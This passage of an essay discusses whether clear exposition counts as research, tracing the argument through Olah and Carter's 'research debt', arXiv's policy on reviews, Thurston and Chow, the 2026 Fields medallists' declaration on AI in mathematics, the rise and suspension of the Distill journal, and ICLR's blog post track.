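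Lucy Keer, an early reader, wanted to take the argument further in drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017). After finishing a physics thesis, she used to say that she loved physics but was bad at research. She describes distillers as people who return to the same material repeatedly because it fascinates them, and who soon disappear from academia because it rewards whoever reaches the research frontier fastest. She suspected that revisiting known material is "a valid route to original research in itself", but she gives no example and cheerfully admits that her enthusiasm is mostly self-interest.

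Olah and Carter could also make a more modest argument. They list the distiller beside the theoretician, the experimentalist and the research engineer as a role that a healthy field needs. Research engineers build the systems on which others run experiments, and they belong to the research community even though few of their programs are discoveries. By this reasoning, distillers deserve jobs and credit for their part in a shared effort, whether or not each explanation contains something new. Olah and Carter wrote that distillers had no career path, no places to learn and few role models. Olah had benefited from informal support, which they called unreliable and hard to build a career on.

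### Why institutions ask for novelty

The best argument for treating exposition as a lesser contribution, or at least a different one, is that institutions can check novelty far more easily than clarity. Experts can usually find out whether a result is new, but an explanation may be clear to one reader and useless to another. A theorem also has only one first proof but can be explained in any number of ways, so a field that gave equal credit for proofs and explanations would soon have a great many explanations.

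This reasoning appears in the rules of arXiv, the server where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers, usually before peer review. According to *Policies for specific content types*, theses and lecture notes should have novel results "like all other content types", and authors should not submit lecture notes that are pedagogical or cover standard material. arXiv does not typically welcome textbooks, though books may contain current reviews that interest professional researchers. Under these rules, Olah's topology essay might get in because it has a theorem, while his LSTM essay looks very much like lecture notes on standard material.

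arXiv has tightened its rules for computer science reviews. Since its announcement *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025), a review article or position paper must pass peer review at a journal or conference before its authors can submit it to arXiv. Ordinary research papers do not need this approval. In a press release quoted by the news site 404 Media, arXiv described the change more as stricter enforcement of old rules than as a new policy. It was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and language models had made such papers easy to produce.

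This is awkward for Olah and Carter, who listed reviews among the things that would make a field easier to learn. A bad review adds to the noise, and explanations written with little effort can increase the debt they are supposed to reduce. The number of papers has grown greatly since they wrote. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, six months before their essay, and 40,363 in a month ten years later. The number had doubled in the last two of those years, partly because of AI tools, and in October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month.

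Most of the flood, however, came from papers other than reviews. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (Antoniak, 2026) used two methods of detecting AI-written text to test the reasoning behind the rule, which had come without figures. AI-written text was more common in reviews than in other papers, but there are so many more other papers that the AI-written ones outnumbered AI-written reviews almost six to one. The rule could also halve the section on computers and society. Moderators with little time have a reason to start where the share of AI-written text is highest, so the rule isn't foolish. But it now subjects even careful surveys by unknown authors to a test that careless experiments don't face.

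### Thurston and Chow

Olah and Carter cite an older reply to the demand for novelty. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston chose to ask how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics" rather than start with how they prove theorems, because the latter question assumes that their progress consists of theorems. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had proposed separate recognized roles for speculating and for proving. Thurston objected that this would only perpetuate the myth that progress can be measured in theorems, and he compared the mistake to printing out the first 10,000 primes. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote. Michael Nielsen, who had helped Olah into the field, later posted the passage on his website in *Bill Thurston on collective progress in mathematics*.

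If the product of mathematics is human understanding, as Thurston argued, then a proof that almost nobody can follow is unfinished, and whoever makes it clear is finishing it. But taken literally, Thurston's view is too broad, because a good school lesson also produces understanding and isn't research. To count as research, an explanation would have to produce understanding that is new to the field, not only to the reader.

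The mathematician Timothy Chow offered a way to draw that line in "A beginner's guide to forcing" (2009), which Olah and Carter also cite. He proposed that mathematics has open exposition problems as well as open research problems. Solving an exposition problem means explaining a subject so that every step seems natural and students feel they could have found the results themselves. His example was forcing, a technique for showing that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle certain questions. Mathematicians could check the proofs and use the method, but in Chow's view every existing treatment left readers feeling that only a genius could have thought of it. He considered his own paper a step in the right direction rather than a solution.

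Chow's idea addresses the worry about endless explanations rather well, because an explanation earns credit when it does something no earlier one did, and an attempt can fail. Judging is still difficult, though. Specialists would have to agree that a subject lacks a good explanation, and if Olah is right about why experts explain badly, they are the readers least able to notice.

### The mathematicians' declaration of 2026

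The question of what research produces became urgent in mathematics once AI systems could solve major open problems. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026). Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems a week earlier. The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Traditionally, they explained, a community would study a new solution through talks, discussions and simplifications until, ideally, it reached a textbook for students. They feared that AI companies were announcing solutions too fast for this, and that ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

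That long process is close to what Olah and Carter call research distillation. The medallists don't mention Olah, Carter or research debt. Olah wanted recognition for people who explain, while the medallists wanted to protect a profession whose usual measure of success machines could now meet. The two arguments are parallel, and Thurston is more likely to have influenced both than Olah is to have influenced the medallists.

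Some mathematicians rejected the premise. Gowers did not sign because he sees a spectrum, from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament was wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argued that mathematicians have always used theorems they never fully digested, and that they can do the same with computer-checked proofs.

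Nguyen's point is a serious challenge to the idea of research debt. If people can safely build on a result without understanding it, reading it takes almost no effort and a poor explanation never holds them back. This argument works best for finished theorems with exact statements. Machine learning has few of those, and someone deciding whether to use an LSTM, or working out why one has failed, can't look the answer up in a proof.

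M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but found their declaration disappointing. In the other Proofs and Prompts response, he pointed out that universities count papers and journals compete for results, so he found it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what mathematicians reward. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to push for different rewards.

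A week after the declaration, Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, made the kind of proposal Doğan had missed. In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), he says universities should give novel "motivated explanations" credit similar to that for proofs of open problems. A motivated explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?" and introduces a new definition only after establishing the problem it solves. This is different from popularization, since it may be that only specialists can follow the explanation. Sanderson concedes that no computer will ever verify such an explanation the way it can verify a proof. But a reader can check whether it is clear where each new idea came from, which he considers close enough to a yes-or-no test for practical purposes.

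He also gives an example of how little credit explanatory work gets now. Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large collection of expert introductions. He said in an interview that people with a Fields Medal feel freer to do such things, and that he probably would not have been offered the job without his. Sanderson thinks it is a shame that anyone should need a Fields Medal to feel justified in doing this work.

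"Visual Information Theory", one of Olah's two best-known explanations, does well on Sanderson's test because it introduces the formula for entropy only after Bob's limited supply of codewords has made it necessary. The other, his LSTM essay, does less well. It explains what each gate does and why a network needs a long memory, but not how the error signal fades during training. Without that, it is hard to see how anyone would have thought of the cell state.

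## Distill, the journal meant to make explanation count

Sanderson wants universities to change what they give credit for. In 2017 Olah and Carter tried to work within the existing rules with Distill, a peer-reviewed journal that published explanations and interactive articles. Universities already rewarded papers in peer-reviewed journals, so researchers would get credit for writing these articles, and more of them would do it. Olah described Distill to 80,000 Hours as an "adaptor" between unusual work and the traditional academic system.

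Without such a journal, researchers who made something that didn't fit in a PDF often got no credit for it unless they also wrote a conventional "proxy" paper, according to Distill's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*.

### Olah's reasons for leaving his blog

Olah's farewell post on his blog, colah, gave three reasons for the move, including a wish to support other research distillers and to make distillation a less risky career. Most distillers explained things as a small, unofficial part of their jobs.

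He also wanted a neutral place to publish with co-authors. Readers give most of the credit for a post on a personal blog to the blog's owner, and a company's blog shuts out collaborators who work elsewhere. Finally, he felt that every new post on his own blog had to match the quality of the old ones, and that it would be an abuse to promote his views on animal welfare to readers who had come for deep learning. He joked that if his technical writing were elsewhere, readers might get "Vegan Cooking with Chris".

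Only the first reason has much to do with academic credit. Any shared website could have provided neutral ground, and any second website would have kept posts about neural networks separate from posts about cooking.

### How Distill worked

Authors wrote their articles as web pages and kept the files in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An editor first decided whether an article was worth reviewing. Outside reviewers then raised problems as GitHub "issues", the threads programmers use to report bugs. The repository could stay private during review, but the editors made it and the reviews public when the article was published. Readers could still raise issues after that, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors might display it in the article's margin.

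In its submission guidelines, Distill asked for scientific integrity, outstanding communication and a significant advance in the research community's dialogue. A new perspective on known results could count as an advance, which is close to Chow's standard for explanations. Distill also warned authors that an article often took 100 hours or more. It accepted new research and occasional essays, datasets and tools as well, so not everything it published was explanation.

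The editors knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for such articles, so they coached authors as well as judging their submissions. They helped design diagrams and improve the writing, unpaid and on top of their normal jobs.

To make Distill look like a primary academic publication, its editors accepted only work that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere. Authors no longer needed a proxy paper, but they also couldn't publish the same work at an established conference. This made Distill riskier for authors, especially those who needed to impress a conservative department, because their work would appear only in a new journal.

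### Twelve papers and a million readers

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers, with over a million unique readers and 2.9 million views in total. Each paper had an average of 23 citations on Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index, but called the comparison "somewhat unfair". A journal that publishes only a few papers can more easily make most of them influential.

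The comparison has other weaknesses. Google Scholar counts citations from preprints, most of which the index leaves out. With only 12 papers, two or three popular ones could supply most of the citations. The average also doesn't separate explanations from new research. The readership is impressive, but Olah's blog had already reached two million reads without a journal.

The theory predicted that more people would write such articles, but Distill published only 12 papers in about two years. The editors attributed this to a shortage of people who could write and edit them. They decided that Distill could stay a small "bespoke" journal, since its job was to make unusual work legitimate, which required quality rather than quantity. This was a reasonable way to build a reputation, but it made the theory harder to test, because a journal that turns most authors away can't show how many people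 would write such articles if they had somewhere to publish.

Coaching an article took 20 to 80 hours. At that rate, the first 12 papers would have needed 240 to 960 hours of volunteers' time, not counting articles that the editors coached and then rejected. In 2018 the editors dropped the promise of coaching and began to judge complete articles as submitted. The journal still published eight papers the following year, according to ML Anthology's *Distill 2019*.

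### Editors as authors

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, criticized the journal in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, published in The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2018. He counted 26 authors on ten articles, including 21 Google employees and 12 editors of Distill. The 12 editors were three people, each counted once per article. Olah had co-authored six of the articles, Carter five and Arvind Satyanarayan one, and Satyanarayan became an editor only after his article came out. But counting articles instead makes Anderson's criticism stronger, because Olah alone co-authored more than half of them.

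Carter and Olah had called Distill "an independent organization". Anderson found no record of it as a legal entity, noted that Google owned its web domain, and got no reply when he emailed the editors. He thought Distill risked looking like a "corporate vanity journal" and advised the editors to separate it from Google and appoint an editorial board. He also suspected that Google kept quiet about its role to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities, but he had no direct evidence.

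Distill had rules for such conflicts. Editors could not handle their own papers, so an outside "acting editor" took over and was named in the public review log. This was better protection than Anderson's article suggests, though the editors still chose who judged their colleague's paper.

On downes.ca, the education writer Stephen Downes dismissed Anderson's article as what one would expect from a blog that largely argues for publishing companies. He replied that researchers already took Distill seriously, so other scholarly publications needed to adapt. Distill's readership is evidence for his view if "seriously" means that people read and used the articles. But Distill's own editors later partly agreed with the pessimists about whether a hiring committee would count a Distill article.

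### A prize without a winner

The Distill Prize was a second attempt to reward explanation. It began with $125,000, of which Olah pledged $25,000. The other funders were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI company DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also administered the prize. According to Distill's prize page, the prize would give annual awards of about $10,000 each from 2018. It was legally separate from the journal and open to work published anywhere. Anderson had assumed that the money was for the journal's best papers and asked how that could be fair.

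Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* describes the foundation's $25,000 grant mainly as a way to encourage a culture of deeply understanding machine-learning systems and to meet researchers who could write clearly about them. The foundation estimated a 10% chance that the prize would not go ahead without its support.

The organizers received 59 entries. Several were lecture series many hours long, which they hadn't expected and had no good way to evaluate. In August 2018 the editors admitted that perfectionism had also slowed them down, and they hoped to announce an award by Thanksgiving. No award appears to have followed. The prize page lists no winner, and the editors didn't mention the prize when they suspended the journal. It is unclear what happened to the money, which would have paid for 12 awards.

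The entries fit poorly with the theory behind the journal. Dozens of people had made explanations, some of them enormous, that somebody thought deserved a prize, so the lack of a journal had not stopped them. The organizers lacked the time and a method to judge the entries.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break, which has since become indefinite. In Distill (2021), they wrote that they no longer believed a journal would lead institutions to reward this work. Open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in Distill didn't sway conservative ones. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a journal's name could make a difference only to the "pretty small group" of institutions in between.

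They had also been wrong about what held authors back. The main obstacles were the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. In the interview, Olah said that people who did this work had a strong inner drive to do it, and that it would be very hard to create career rewards large enough to attract others. Even if institutions treated a tutorial like a typical paper, it would take "five times more effort" to produce.

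If Olah is right that a tutorial takes five times as much effort as a paper, it would earn a fifth as much credit per hour even if Distill made the two count equally. But he offered the number as an illustration in conversation, and it isn't clear what it compares. A fifth of Distill's 100 hours is 20, which may be enough to write up an ordinary paper but is rarely enough to do the research in it.

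Coaching authors made the editors' position worse. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves, and then had to decide whether to accept them. Their advice often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's foundations. Some authors offered co-authorship in return. That would have been fair, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently and would add to the number of editors publishing in their own journal.

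The editors saw that number as a strength, since few people wanted to make such articles and many of those who did naturally ended up running Distill. They still turned away several articles by editors that they believed readers would value, because critics saw publishing editors' work as a sign of corruption. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became as slow as an ordinary journal's. The editors also worried that Distill's existence discouraged others from starting something better. They considered handing it over, but felt protective of its "quirkiness" and preferred to preserve it as it was.

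The account is candid, and people who give up a theory after years of work on it deserve some trust, but it is still the founders' judgement. They gave no figures for jobs or promotions won with a Distill article, and they couldn't compare their authors with similar researchers who had no such journal. They were also exhausted, and it is easier to give up exhausting work after deciding that it doesn't achieve its purpose.

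A journal that paid its editors and didn't expect 100 hours' work might have attracted more authors than Distill did. Five years is also a short time for hiring committees to learn to trust a new journal. Distill's experience is strong evidence against the idea that a volunteer journal can change academic incentives by publishing a few superb articles a year, but much weaker evidence about what a larger or less demanding journal would do.

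One of Distill's experiments suggests that credit can matter. In 2019 it published a discussion of a disputed paper on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Critics wrote short papers about it under their own names instead of reviewing it anonymously. Olah said people spent months on what were effectively reviews. The editors concluded that reviewers will work far harder when the paper matters to their field and others will see the review as a scientific contribution. They could not tell which of the two conditions had made the difference.

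### Self-publication and the Transformer Circuits Thread

The editors recommended self-publication for most articles when they closed the journal to submissions. Many physicists and machine-learning researchers already self-published on arXiv. Authors who wanted interactive figures could give an article its own website, as researcher David Ha and his collaborators had done with Distill's free template. Such a site belongs to no single author or institution, so it also provides the neutral venue that Olah had wanted in 2017.

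The editors argued that authors get faster and more useful feedback from colleagues they ask for comments than from journals, because the colleagues are helping someone they know rather than judging whether a paper should be published. They accepted that peer review can catch errors and help junior researchers who have nobody to ask, but doubted that it does either very well. For self-publication, junior researchers' lack of contacts is a more serious problem than uncaught errors. A student may have neither the colleagues to read a draft nor the audience for the finished article that a well-known researcher has.

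In December 2021, Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic began his next project, the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website of articles that try to reverse engineer language models. It continues the approach of Distill's Circuits Thread, a series of short articles on the inner workings of image networks. Distill's editors had worried in 2018 that their standards discouraged researchers from sharing early results. The new site also publishes unfinished work, and in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". The Thread has lasted about as long as Distill did. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of its feed, lists a new paper from July 2026.

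The Thread is weak evidence that self-publication can replace a journal for explanations. It mostly presents Anthropic's own discoveries, and Anthropic pays the people who write it, so they depend much less on a university's approval. It is also a company site, the kind of venue Olah criticized in 2017 for excluding outside collaborators.

### Peer-reviewed blog posts at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, took the opposite lesson and made recognition easier to earn. Its *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* proposed rewarding researchers for summarizing past work, developing new intuitions about it and pointing out its flaws. It compared the plan to the work of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians who wrote textbooks because there were no up-to-date ones.

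ICLR's blog post track opened in 2022. Its organizers still hold much the same theory that Distill's editors gave up, that few researchers keep an active blog because posts earn less recognition than papers. Their 2026 call adds that many who do are already well established or work for companies with teams of designers. But the organizers reject Distill's standard by name. They want to avoid "heavily engineered" posts that take 100 hours, and ask for ideas and clear writing instead of elaborate interactive figures.

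Reviewers don't know who wrote a post, and they judge it partly on clarity and teaching quality. Authors may not use a post to advertise their own or their lab's earlier publications, and must declare any ties to the people whose papers they discuss. These rules avoid much of the trouble Distill had with its editors' articles.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | more than 60 | 20 |
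| 2025 | 96 | 48 |
| 2026 | no figure | 56 listed |

The figures for the first year come from ICLR's 2024 announcement, and those for 2025 come from its *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. The 2026 figure is a count of the posts on ICLR's site. The track was doing well that year, and its authors presented their posts as posters at the main conference in April, according to *BlogTrack 2026*. The track accepted more than twice as many posts in 2025 alone as Distill published papers from its launch through 2019.

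This suggests that Distill's editors gave up on venues too completely. Researchers will submit to a recognized venue if the work takes a reasonable amount of time. Still, some of them might have written their posts anyway, and many posts aren't explanations. The 2026 collection includes new algorithms and a re-examination of a paper from the previous year's conference, which traces many of that paper's findings to likely bugs. Other posts are what Olah and Carter had asked for. Clara Meister, for example, wrote out the full derivation of UnigramLM, a method of splitting text into pieces for language models, because no clear one seemed to exist.

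### Whether tools and AI remove the bottleneck

ICLR reduced the effort by asking for less. Another way is to make ambitious articles easier to produce. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) points out that each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer, and that the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. It proposes interactive figures that any author could cite and embed, much as programmers reuse code. A researcher who used a standard method of plotting data could then insert an existing explanation of it instead of building one.

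Someone would have to build the first collection of figures, which Oderinwale admits would take a lot of work. The essay also recommends shared editing on the model of Wikipedia, but notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on arXiv papers, have no comments. Because easier tools don't create volunteers, Oderinwale also wants grants and academic credit for distillation. The lack of such credit is the problem Distill had set out to solve.

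AI could do some of the missing work. ViviDoc, the 2026 system that generates interactive documents, handles design and programming, two skills that Distill's editors rarely found combined with scientific expertise. Olah divided a good explanation into a clear way of thinking about the topic and good execution, and such tools help most obviously with execution. But Goh found the gap in his understanding of momentum because he had to build the figure himself, and an author who has a model build it may never notice such a gap.

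Making explanations faster to produce may not change the incentive either. If a tutorial takes five times the effort of a paper and AI halves the effort of both, the tutorial still takes five times as much. AI has to speed up explanation more than it speeds up ordinary research, and the surge of submissions to arXiv suggests that ordinary papers have become much easier to write too. Somebody also has to check whether a generated explanation is correct and better than the existing ones. Distill's editors were already overwhelmed when every article took its authors 100 hours, and an author who can produce one in an afternoon will send them many more.
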